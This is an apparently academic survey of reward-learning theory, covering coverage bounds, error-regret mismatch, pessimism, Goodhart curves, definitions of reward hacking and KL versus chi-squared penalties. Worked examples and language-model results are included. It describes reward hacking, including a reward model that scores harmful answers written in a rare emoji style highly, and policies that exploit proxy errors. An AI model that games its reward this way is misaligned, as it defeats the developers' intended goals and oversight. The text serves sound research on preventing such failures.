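C(π) is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the data, and it is infinite if the policy ever does something that has zero probability in the data. (The constant K in EPIC's regret bound is a similar measure, but it uses the largest ratio of probabilities. If no ratio exceeds K, C is at most √K.)

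A mean squared error of 0.01 is a root-mean-square error of 0.1. With χ² = 99, C is √100 = 10 and the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. This is the whole range of the reward, so the learned score places no limit on the policy's true return.

The error can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose an employer learns the courier's reward from a log in which 99% of deliveries went by road A and 1% by road B. Road A earns 0.55, and the learned reward is exact there. Road B ruins the parcels and earns 0, but the learned reward gives it 1. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. A courier trained on this reward always takes road B, so w is 100 for B and 0 for A, and the average of w² is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The learned reward overstates the return by 1.0 per delivery. If the same mean squared error came from an error of 0.1 on both roads, no policy's score could be off by more than 0.1. The bound is the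 same in both cases because it uses only the average squared error, not the error on each road.

For episodes of H steps, the same argument applies to visitation distributions, and the bound is H times as large.

Coverage can fail because the prompts differ or because the answers do. Tang and colleagues show that C(π) is at most C_prompt × C_response. The first factor compares deployment prompts with labelled prompts. The second compares the policy's answers with the answers in the data, using the prompt where they differ most. Suppose 10% of labelled prompts but 50% of deployment prompts are medical. Then C_prompt = √(0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × (5/9)²) = 1.67. If the policy writes every answer in a style that makes up 4% of the answers in the data, C_response = √(1/0.04) = 5. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is 0.83. Labelling prompts in the deployment proportions would lower it to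 0.50 if the error stayed the same. Lowering it further would require comparisons of answers in that style, or a policy that uses the style less.

The split bound can be much looser than the original. If the policy adopts the new style for one prompt in a thousand and the prompts haven't shifted, C(π) is 1.01 but C_response is 5.

The original bound can also be loose. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that was one in a million in the data, and is otherwise unchanged. Its KL divergence from the data is only 0.08, but C is 10, so the bound is again 1.0. An error on 1% of answers can't cause that much loss, and the true limit is about 0.11.

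C can therefore be large even when the KL divergence is small, and it must be large when the divergence is large, because C is at least e^(KL/2). For example, a divergence of 0.05 per token adds up to 25 over a 500-token answer, which makes C at least 268,000. The coefficient treats each distinct answer separately, so it doesn't account for a reward model's ability to generalise from one answer to a similar one. Developers also can't easily measure the other factor. Tang and colleagues point out that pairwise preferences usually don't reveal the mean squared error of the scores.

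The full bound also includes an error from clipping the KL penalty and a sampling error from testing on a limited number of prompts. If we ignore the KL penalty, testing on 10,000 prompts with one answer each reduces the sampling error to about 0.03 with 95% confidence. More test prompts don't reduce the reward error, because the same reward model scores every answer.

### From evaluation error to regret

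The coverage bound applies to evaluation error, the difference between one policy's learned and intended returns. A policy can have no evaluation error and still have high regret. Suppose road B again makes up 1% of the log, but it actually earns 1 and the learned reward gives it 0. The trained courier stays on road A, where the learned reward is exact. Its evaluation error is zero, but it earns 0.45 less per delivery than it would on road B.

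To bound regret, let π′ be the best policy for the intended reward. Adding and subtracting the learned returns gives

deployment regret = [J_r′(π′) − J_r(π′)] + [J_r(π′) − J_r(π)] + [J_r(π) − J_r′(π)].

The first bracket is how much the learned reward undervalues the best policy, and the last is how much it overvalues the trained one. The coverage bound applies to each. The middle bracket is at most the training regret, so

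deployment regret ≤ training regret + (C(π′) + C(π)) · (root-mean-square reward error).

In the last example, C(π) is close to 1 but C(π′) is 10, and the loss comes from the poor coverage of π′. (If training includes a KL penalty with weight β, even perfect training can leave the middle bracket as high as β times the KL divergence of π′ from the starting model.)

Tang and colleagues note that Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees for RLHF on a fixed dataset that depend on how well the data cover the target policy. But covering π′ isn't enough for ordinary training. Nobody knows C(π) until training has finished, because π is whichever policy the learned reward favours. A guarantee before training requires either data that cover every policy training might choose or a training method that avoids poorly covered policies.

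### When low average error permits high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies which data distributions guarantee that a reward model with low average error leads to low regret. Error here is the average absolute reward error divided by the range of r′. For chosen limits ε and L, a data distribution is safe if, for every reward model with error at most ε, every policy optimal for that model has relative regret below L. The paper uses the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has low error but whose optimal policy has high regret. Lukas Fluri, the lead author, sets out the theorems in a LessWrong post.

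Their first result is positive. If the data give every state and action some probability, there is always an ε small enough to make them safe. Without regularisation, it suffices that

ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] · (range of J_r′ / range of r′) · (smallest data probability) · L.

The condition includes the smallest probability because the regret identity multiplies each reward error by a difference in visit counts, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) even for a state-action pair that is rare in the data. The average error weights each pair's error by that pair's probability in the data, so the unweighted sum of errors can be as large as the average error divided by the smallest probability. This argument gives the condition without the √2.

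Even in the most favourable environment, ε must be below the smallest probability times L/√2, because the range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards. With a million equally common state-action pairs and L = 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward range.

The second result fixes ε first and then identifies unsafe data distributions. The construction requires a policy with relative regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs that this policy visits must have a total probability below ε under the data distribution.

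1. Copy the intended reward everywhere except on those pairs.
2. Give those pairs the highest value that the intended reward takes anywhere.
3. No reward has changed by more than the full range, and the changed pairs have a total probability below ε, so the average error is below ε.
4. The bad policy now earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal for this reward model.

In the courier's log, taking road B is the worst policy and makes up 1% of the data. With any tolerance above 1%, a reward model can meet the tolerance and still send every delivery down road B, for a relative regret of 100%. The two results are compatible because ε can depend on the data distribution in the first but is fixed beforehand in the second.

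Lukas Fluri's post gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. This style is so rare in the data that a reward model could give harmful answers written in it a high score with almost no effect on its average error. A policy trained on that reward model could then learn to give such answers.

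Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair, any data distribution must give at least one of them a probability of ε or less. For example, if ε = 0.01 and there are a hundred separate harmful styles, at least one will get 1% of the labels or less, however the developers divide the labels.

Regularisation doesn't remove the problem. If training penalises deviation from a reference policy, a small enough ε guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference isn't already optimal for the penalised intended reward. For a fixed ε, the construction still works if a worst-case deterministic policy has a low enough probability under the data. That probability must be lower than without the penalty, because the inflated reward also has to outweigh the penalty.

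RLHF is a special case, in which the reference policy also generates the answers that people compare. Data from this policy are unsafe if each prompt has at least one bad answer that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score. The extra score a bad answer needs to dominate the output therefore grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its weight in the training data falls in direct proportion to its rarity. Suppose β = 0.05, a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a million, and all other answers have equal scores. If the bad answer's score is higher by 0.92, the trained policy gives it 99% of the time, but an error of that size adds less than 0.000001 to the average error. A cap on scores helps with the rarest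 answers. If no score can exceed another by more than 1, an answer rarer than about two in a billion can't reach even half of the policy's output in this example.

These are existence results, so one bad reward model is enough for a distribution to count as unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning as a black box, and Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He considers the results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use and a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

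Training also has to find the bad policy. A run that samples 25,600 answers has only about a 2.5% chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer even once, so the policy would rarely learn how well that answer scores. Training could still reach the bad policy gradually if the intermediate answers scored increasingly well. The theorems therefore don't predict how often RLHF fails. They do show that, contrary to a common inference, a low average error on held-out data doesn't guarantee a good policy.

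The researchers also derive a list of linear inequalities that describes exactly which distributions are safe when training is unregularised. Computing these inequalities requires the intended reward, the dynamics and the high-regret policies, so developers can check them only in toy problems.

### Overestimates, underestimates and pessimism

The reward model in the construction overvalues a bad option that the data rarely contain. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why such errors do more harm than undervaluing a good option. For anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, they prove that the loss is at most the sum of two terms:

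- the smallest value, over all options, of (the option's shortfall from the best) + (true value − estimated value);
- the largest value, over all options, of (estimated value − true value).

The first term is small if even one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low, but the second is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. With two options, the errors can do equal harm, since the courier loses as much by undervaluing the good road as by overvaluing the bad one. With many options, overvaluing does more harm, because other good options can make up for an undervalued one, but one overvalued bad option is enough to cause a bad choice.

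Their example has 1,000 actions, each with a reward of either 0 or 1. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one trial of each. There is a 99.996% chance that at least one of these bad actions gave a reward of 1 in its only trial, making its estimated value 1. The good action's estimate will almost certainly be slightly below 1, so choosing the action with the highest estimate nearly always selects a bad one and loses 0.98 in expected reward. Yet the root-mean-square error of the estimates is only about 0.03 when each action is weighted by its number of trials.

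Pessimism means choosing the option with the best lower bound instead of the best estimate. One trial gives almost no information about an action's value, so the bad actions have very low lower bounds, while 10,000 trials put the good action's lower bound close to 0.99. Buckman and colleagues prove that full pessimism removes the second term and doubles the allowance for uncertainty in the first. The data then need to cover only one good policy well. The deduction must be larger where the data are thinner, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate would not change the ranking.

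The coverage coefficient can supply such a deduction. Let b(π) be C(π) times the root-mean-square reward error, and choose the policy that maximises J_r(π) − b(π). This quantity never exceeds the policy's intended return. For π′ it is at most 2b(π′) below the intended return, so the chosen policy's regret is at most 2b(π′), and its own coverage has dropped out of the bound. In the log where road B ruins the parcels, always taking road A scores 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 and always taking road B scores 1 − 1 = 0. The best policy by this measure takes road B on 6% of deliveries and loses only 0.03 per delivery, against 0.55 for ordinary training. (Buckman and colleagues also find that pessimistic policies often mix actions.)

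Pessimism leads to a worse choice when the rare option is good. In the log where road B really earns 1, a pessimistic courier still avoids it. More data on road B would fix this for methods that estimate uncertainty, because the deduction would shrink.

A simpler kind of pessimism penalises every departure from the policy that generated the data, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. This penalty remains however much data there is, so the method may never reach the optimal policy. Buckman and colleagues consider uncertainty-based deductions strictly better in principle, but in 2020 they knew of no non-trivial way to calculate them for neural networks.

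They tested these predictions in an 8 × 8 grid world, averaging over 1,000 trials, and on four simplified Atari games, with three trials each. Ordinary optimisation did well on data from random behaviour and badly on data from a near-optimal policy, because such data contain little information about other actions. In the grid world, uncertainty-based pessimism did best overall. In the games, where they could test only the simpler penalty, it matched the performance of good demonstrations and improved somewhat on more varied data. In Freeway, however, the penalised policy barely improved on copying the data, although ordinary optimisation was nearly optimal on moderately random data.

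### Reward-model accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Recent benchmarks show that reward models can lose accuracy outside familiar data. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on answers that differ in style but not in correctness. The best model picked the preferred answer in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The highest accuracy at picking the best of several answers was 49.27%. The benchmark used preferences that vary more than usual, and it didn't track a policy's answers during training.

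Even small edits to the input can cause reward errors. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should not change how the answers rank. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 kinds of edit in the benchmark. The models' accuracy fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance, so they often preferred the worse answer. A policy may therefore be able to get an inflated score just by rewording a familiar answer. *reWordBench* also found that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust to other kinds of edit. Answers produced using this reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with answers produced using a standard one.

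Benchmark accuracy can also fail to predict which reward model is better to train on. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models as judges of answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. One pair of judges is too few to tell how common this is, but the result is consistent with the coverage argument. Two reward models can agree with people equally often on a fixed set of answers and still differ greatly on the answers a policy learns to produce.

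Reward models don't always lose accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. It measured true accuracy by checking all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key that the reward never used. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The judge also scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 96% of the time. The evaluation error was small and in the less harmful direction, but the conditions were favourable, with a small policy, a short run and questions that have definite answers. An average shortfall also doesn't rule out inflated scores for a few rare answers, which longer training might make common.

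## What stronger optimisation of a proxy reward does

A proxy reward can work well under light training and badly under heavy training, even though neither the proxy nor the intended reward has changed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results are a reasonable measure of what students know until the pressure to do well makes cheating worthwhile. Below, r is the proxy, r′ is the intended reward, and only the strength of optimisation varies.

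### Why the intended return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Together the points form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents, whose corners are policies that never randomise. As in *STARC*, each reward function is represented by the direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between r and r′ is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

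The courier with three roads earns (0.55, 0.50, 0.30) on A, B and C under the proxy and (0.45, 0.60, 0.30) under the intended reward. A policy is a share of deliveries for each road, so the polytope is a triangle. Subtracting the average pay gives the directions (0.10, 0.05, −0.15) for the proxy and (0, 0.15, −0.15) for the intended reward, which are 41° apart.

1. The courier starts by choosing roads at random. Ten deliveries return 4.50 under both rewards.
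2. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, which means more of A, slightly more of B and less of C. The angle is below 90°, so the intended return rises too.
3. The share of road C reaches zero when A has 5/9 of the deliveries and B has 4/9. The proxy return is now 5.28 and the intended return 5.17.
4. The only way left to raise the proxy return is to replace B with A. By the end the proxy return is 5.50, but the intended return has fallen back to 4.50.

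The intended return falls because of the sides of the polytope. Training can follow the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then it has to move along that side. Moving along the side can lower the intended return only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the side. For the courier, those angles are 41° and 11°, so the return can fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that on a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. Later moves can therefore point further from the proxy's direction, which leaves more room for them to lower the intended return.

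Real training only approximates steepest ascent, but the same thing happens when an entropy bonus controls the strength of optimisation. The table shows the courier's returns over ten deliveries at different temperatures.

| Temperature α | Return under the proxy | Return under the intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.2 | 4.96 | 4.86 |
| 0.1 | 5.20 | 4.97 |
| 0.05 | 5.35 | 4.89 |
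| 0.02 | 5.46 | 4.61 |
| Near zero | 5.50 | 4.50 |

To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, cliff worlds, trees and random environments. For each one they drew a random intended reward and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies at increasing distances. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Larger angles between the proxy and the intended reward tended to go with larger falls (correlation 0.29), while the number of states made no significant difference. Most falls seem to have been small. In follow-up tests on random environments, the fitted average fall stayed below 3% of the achievable range at any number of states. Blends of random rewards are not much like the proxies people design, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often a real proxy fails.

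### Stopping before the fall

Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Consider a training step at an angle β to the proxy's direction. Its angle to the intended reward's direction is then at most β + θ, and it can lower the intended return only if that sum exceeds 90°. This is the same as saying that cos β is less than sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is cos β times the length of the proxy's direction, so the developer can check the condition without knowing the intended reward:

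stop as soon as (gain in proxy return)/(distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction).

(The printed pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but the corollary that states the rule has it right.)

For the courier, the gain per unit of distance on the second leg is 0.19 times the length of the proxy's direction. This ratio is less than sin 41° (0.66), so the rule stops training at the corner of the path, where the intended return is 5.17. Training would continue to the end only if the developer knew that the two rewards were within 11° of each other.

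If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the rule stops at the policy on the training path with the highest worst-case return over all intended rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. Otherwise, it may stop at a worse policy, but the intended return still never falls along the way.

The rule can stop training too early, because it stops as soon as further training would lower the return under any candidate for the intended reward, even if it would raise the return under most of them. In the experiments it prevented every fall in intended return, but stopping early lost an average of between about 10% of that return in random environments and 44% in cliff worlds. The median loss was about 0.1% or less in random environments and over 40% in cliff worlds. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential, since ordinary training can end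 with a higher intended return.

The rule also depends on having the right value of θ. If the true angle is larger, the trained policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Expert scores on a sample of behaviour could be used to estimate θ, but the visit counts are hard to estimate in large environments.

### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

One might hope to find proxies that need no stopping rule. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π₂ such that

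J_r(π) > J_r(π₂) and J_r′(π) < J_r′(π₂).

A proxy reward and an intended reward form an unhackable pair if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the intended return. A pair is trivially unhackable if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, no other pairs are unhackable.

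This follows from the geometry: if the angle between r and r′ is above zero, some direction makes an acute angle with one and an obtuse angle with the other. A policy that gives every action a nonzero probability lies inside the polytope, so it can move slightly in any direction. A small move in that direction raises one return and lowers the other. The argument does not depend on the environment. It also applies when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because that set still has room for a small move in every direction.

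If the set of policies is finite, however, as it is when policies can't randomise, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the robot can randomise, the first proxy is hackable too. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and nothing else scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

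Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It compares all policies, including ones that training would never produce, and ignores the size of the loss. It also counts a policy with low proxy return and high intended return as evidence of hackability, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. Nearly all of the pairs of proxy and intended rewards that Karwowski and colleagues tested must have been hackable, yet the intended return fell in only about a fifth of cases.

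The definition of unhackability is easier to satisfy when it covers fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two, the best policy for the proxy and a reference policy, and proves that its proxy is unhackable relative to that pair. For these two policies, unhackability requires only that optimising the proxy leaves people no worse off than the reference policy would.

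### Comparing the result with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on that question. In their account, a designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few automated cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally.

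Let π₀ be the reference policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A correlated proxy is a reward r whose correlation ρ with r′ is positive over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower intended return than π₀. In the traffic simulator, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up motorway traffic and raised the average speed, but drivers on the ramps remained stuck.

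The two definitions can disagree, depending on the reference policy π₀. The courier's pair of rewards is hackable because "always A" earns more than "always B" under the proxy but less under the intended reward. If the reference policy chooses roads at random, the fully trained courier earns 4.50, the same as the reference, so no reward hacking has occurred. If instead the reference policy takes road B on 60% of deliveries and each of the other roads on 20%, the reference earns 5.10, more than the trained courier. The two rewards still have a correlation of 0.75 under this policy, so the same trained courier counts as a case of hacking.

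The definition leads to a lower bound on the intended return. Write J for the average reward per step, σ and σ′ for the standard deviations of r and r′ under π₀, and χ² for the chi-squared divergence between the visitation distributions of π and π₀. Then

[J_r′(π) − J_r′(π₀)]/σ′ ≥ (1/ρ) · {[J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)]/σ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)}.

The proof is close to that of the coverage bound.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀. Call the results z and z′.
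2. The quantity z − ρz′ is the part of the proxy that the intended reward doesn't account for. Its mean under π₀ is 0 and its variance is 1 − ρ².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under π is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²).
4. Rearranging for the mean of z′ under π gives the bound.

For the courier with a random reference policy, ρ is 0.76. At the corner of the training path, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.40 over ten deliveries, and the true gain is 0.67. For "always A" it guarantees exactly 0, which is also the true figure. (A tighter version by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, who use it to train against the worst reward that fits the correlation, gives the exact gain in both cases.)

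The bound suggests maximising J_r(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), so the penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker. The courier's best policy under this objective takes road A on 59% of deliveries and road B on the rest, which returns 5.12 under the intended reward. The bound doesn't always guarantee an improvement, because Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side is never positive. Like the coverage bound, it doesn't apply to a policy that does things π₀ never does. Setting λ also requires a value for ρ, which depends on the intended reward, and nobody has that reward in full.

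### When a loss counts as catastrophic

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy that falls slightly short of the reference policy and a catastrophic one both count as reward hacking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that this single reference point provides no scale, and that the reference policy could be so good that falling below it does no harm. They add that a hackable pair of reward functions, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, may lead to a beneficial policy. Regret has a similar weakness, since a policy can fall far short of the best one and still be useful.

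Their definition uses two reference values. The baseline value V₀ is the expected intended return if nobody deploys the agent at all. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected intended return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. To make this precise, they take the probability distribution over sequences that the shortest computer program can describe, and require it to be independent of the intended reward. For a degree η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

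V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 0 the agent has merely done no good, while at η = 1 it has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary arrangement of it. A robot that knocks over a vase is below the baseline, but its η is tiny.

In the paper's grid world, people have already moved the state close to a spot they like and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because good and bad spots are equally likely at every location. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

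Marklund and colleagues chose the orthogonal value over the worst case because people usually worry that misaligned AI will be indifferent, not malicious. In the building game Minecraft, a random arrangement of blocks is terrible for someone who has spent years building a city, but it almost certainly isn't the arrangement that person would hate most. Their argument that every sufficiently simple distribution is this bad is informal and depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the ideal city the simplest state. The definition also makes sense only if V₀ is above V⊥. It provides a scale for predictions about when optimising a proxy leads to catastrophe, which Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments lack, but it doesn't make those predictions itself.

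### Measured curves in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and tracked both scores as optimisation increased. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

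- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Karwowski and colleagues report that the pattern became less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the set-up, with a larger reward model as the intended objective and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median score from the larger model over five training runs.

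| Policy | Score from the larger model |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

The harm from training without a penalty was much larger than the gain from training with one. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the spread across the KL runs. The figures are for the best penalty weight tried, which was chosen using the larger model's scores. A developer with only a proxy wouldn't have those scores. The larger model is itself a proxy for human judgement, and the researchers didn't train a policy on it for comparison because they found that a policy optimised strongly enough could hack it too.

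Tests with an answer key avoid that problem. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, ran best-of-n with two language models and four reward models on the maths and general-knowledge benchmarks GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. They report that best-of-n gets worse beyond a critical n. In the *Calibrated Decision Rewards* run, however, the reward stayed close to the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so such a decline isn't inevitable at every scale of optimisation.

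To see how the decline happens, suppose 99% of a model's answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless but get a score of 1. The root-mean-square reward error is then 0.1.

| Number of answers n | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
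| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

At first, drawing more answers mostly finds better ones. After about ten, further improvement is small, and each extra draw is another chance of getting a worthless answer with the highest proxy reward.

The coverage bound limits how bad this can get. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as the starting model does, so its coverage coefficient is at most √n, and the average score overstates the average quality by at most √n times the root-mean-square error. Jain and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that the regret of best-of-n can grow at about this rate. The same work shows that, for every method that samples answers from the starting model and is given their scores, there is a case where its regret relative to a target policy is at least a quarter of the target's coverage coefficient times the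 root-mean-square error. Best-of-n can do much worse than this limit as n increases, because its regret can keep growing while the target's coverage coefficient stays the same.

Jain and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the scores before choosing. They added it to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model, but it also makes the choice depend less strictly on the scores. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale β, the choice approaches the softmax policy with a KL penalty of weight β as n grows. In the example, β = 0.1 keeps the share of worthless answers at about 9% and the average quality at 0.82 even for unlimited n. If the scale is right and the reward errors are normally distributed, the regret is within a constant factor of Huang and colleagues' limit. But the right scale depends on the unknown coverage coefficient, and n has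 to be very large, above roughly 10,000 in a typical case the paper describes. Their second method, which uses a χ² penalty, needs fewer samples.

### When a KL penalty helps and when it fails

Suppose the learned score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent under the starting model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy reweights each answer by exp(score/β), which is the product of a factor for quality and a factor for error. Because quality and error are independent, the policy shifts towards better answers just as it would with no error. Lowering β therefore keeps raising the average true quality, and the error only inflates the score.

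This requires the average of exp(error/β) to be finite. The average is finite for light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, where extreme values are exponentially rare, but infinite for heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in the heavy-tailed case some policies can reach an arbitrarily high score at a very small KL divergence while being no better than the starting model.

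For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and the average error among these answers is 1.5 million. A policy that raises their probability to 0.001, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1,500 in average score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.03, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. Its average quality is unchanged, since the extreme answers are no better than the rest. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26.

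A χ² penalty would block this policy because the χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The square root of the divergence is about a million here, far more than the gain in score. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also holds for heavy tails if the rewards have finite variance under the reference policy.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so their result is more of a warning about future rewards than an explanation of current failures. Training would also have to find such a policy, but it would practically never sample an answer with probability 10⁻¹⁸.

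Light tails aren't sufficient either, because the argument for the KL penalty holds only if the errors are also independent of quality. In the best-of-n example, no error exceeds 1, but all the inflated answers are worthless. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.01 raises the share of these answers from 9% to about 50%.

A separate problem arises in tasks with many steps, because the usual KL penalty compares the actions that the trained and reference policies choose, not the states they reach. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

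| Policy for the diabetes patient | Intended return (thousands) |
| --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained without a penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the intended reward | −43.4 |

Switching from actions to visitation distributions mattered far more here than switching from KL to χ². Penalising differences in visitation distributions required training a second network to estimate them, because they can't be calculated directly in a large environment. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties based on actions and on visitation distributions are the same. They differ once a language model acts over several turns or uses tools, because its early actions then affect which situations it meets later.

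## Training before the deployment reward is known

A developer who doesn't know which reward will apply in deployment may still be able to narrow it down to a set of candidates. For example, a hospital might know the range of weights its doctors will give to side effects, and a designer might know roughly how closely a proxy tracks the intended reward. The developer can then train a policy for the whole set instead of for one reward.

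### Three rules for choosing a policy

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and C without knowing which of two rewards applies. Under reward 1, A pays 0.90 and C pays 0.50. Under reward 2, A pays 0.20 and C pays 0.35. Three rules are in common use:

- best average return: give each reward a weight and maximise the weighted average of the returns;
- max-min: maximise the return under whichever reward is worst for the policy;
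- minimax regret: minimise the regret under whichever reward gives the policy the most regret.

The table weights the two rewards equally.

| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Always C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A with probability 8/11 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

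The average rule picks A, as it would for any weight on reward 1 above 3/11. Max-min picks C, because its worst case is 0.35 and A's is 0.20. If the agent has to commit to a single action, minimax regret picks A, because its maximum regret is 0.15 and C's is 0.40.

Mixing the two actions can't raise the worst-case return, because every policy earns less under reward 2 than under reward 1, and any use of A lowers the return under reward 2. Mixing can reduce the worst-case regret, however. An agent that picks A with probability q has a regret of 0.40(1 − q) under reward 1 and 0.15q under reward 2. The worst-case regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 8/11, where it is 0.11. No policy can do better, because if reward 1 applies with probability 3/11, both actions have an average regret of 0.11.

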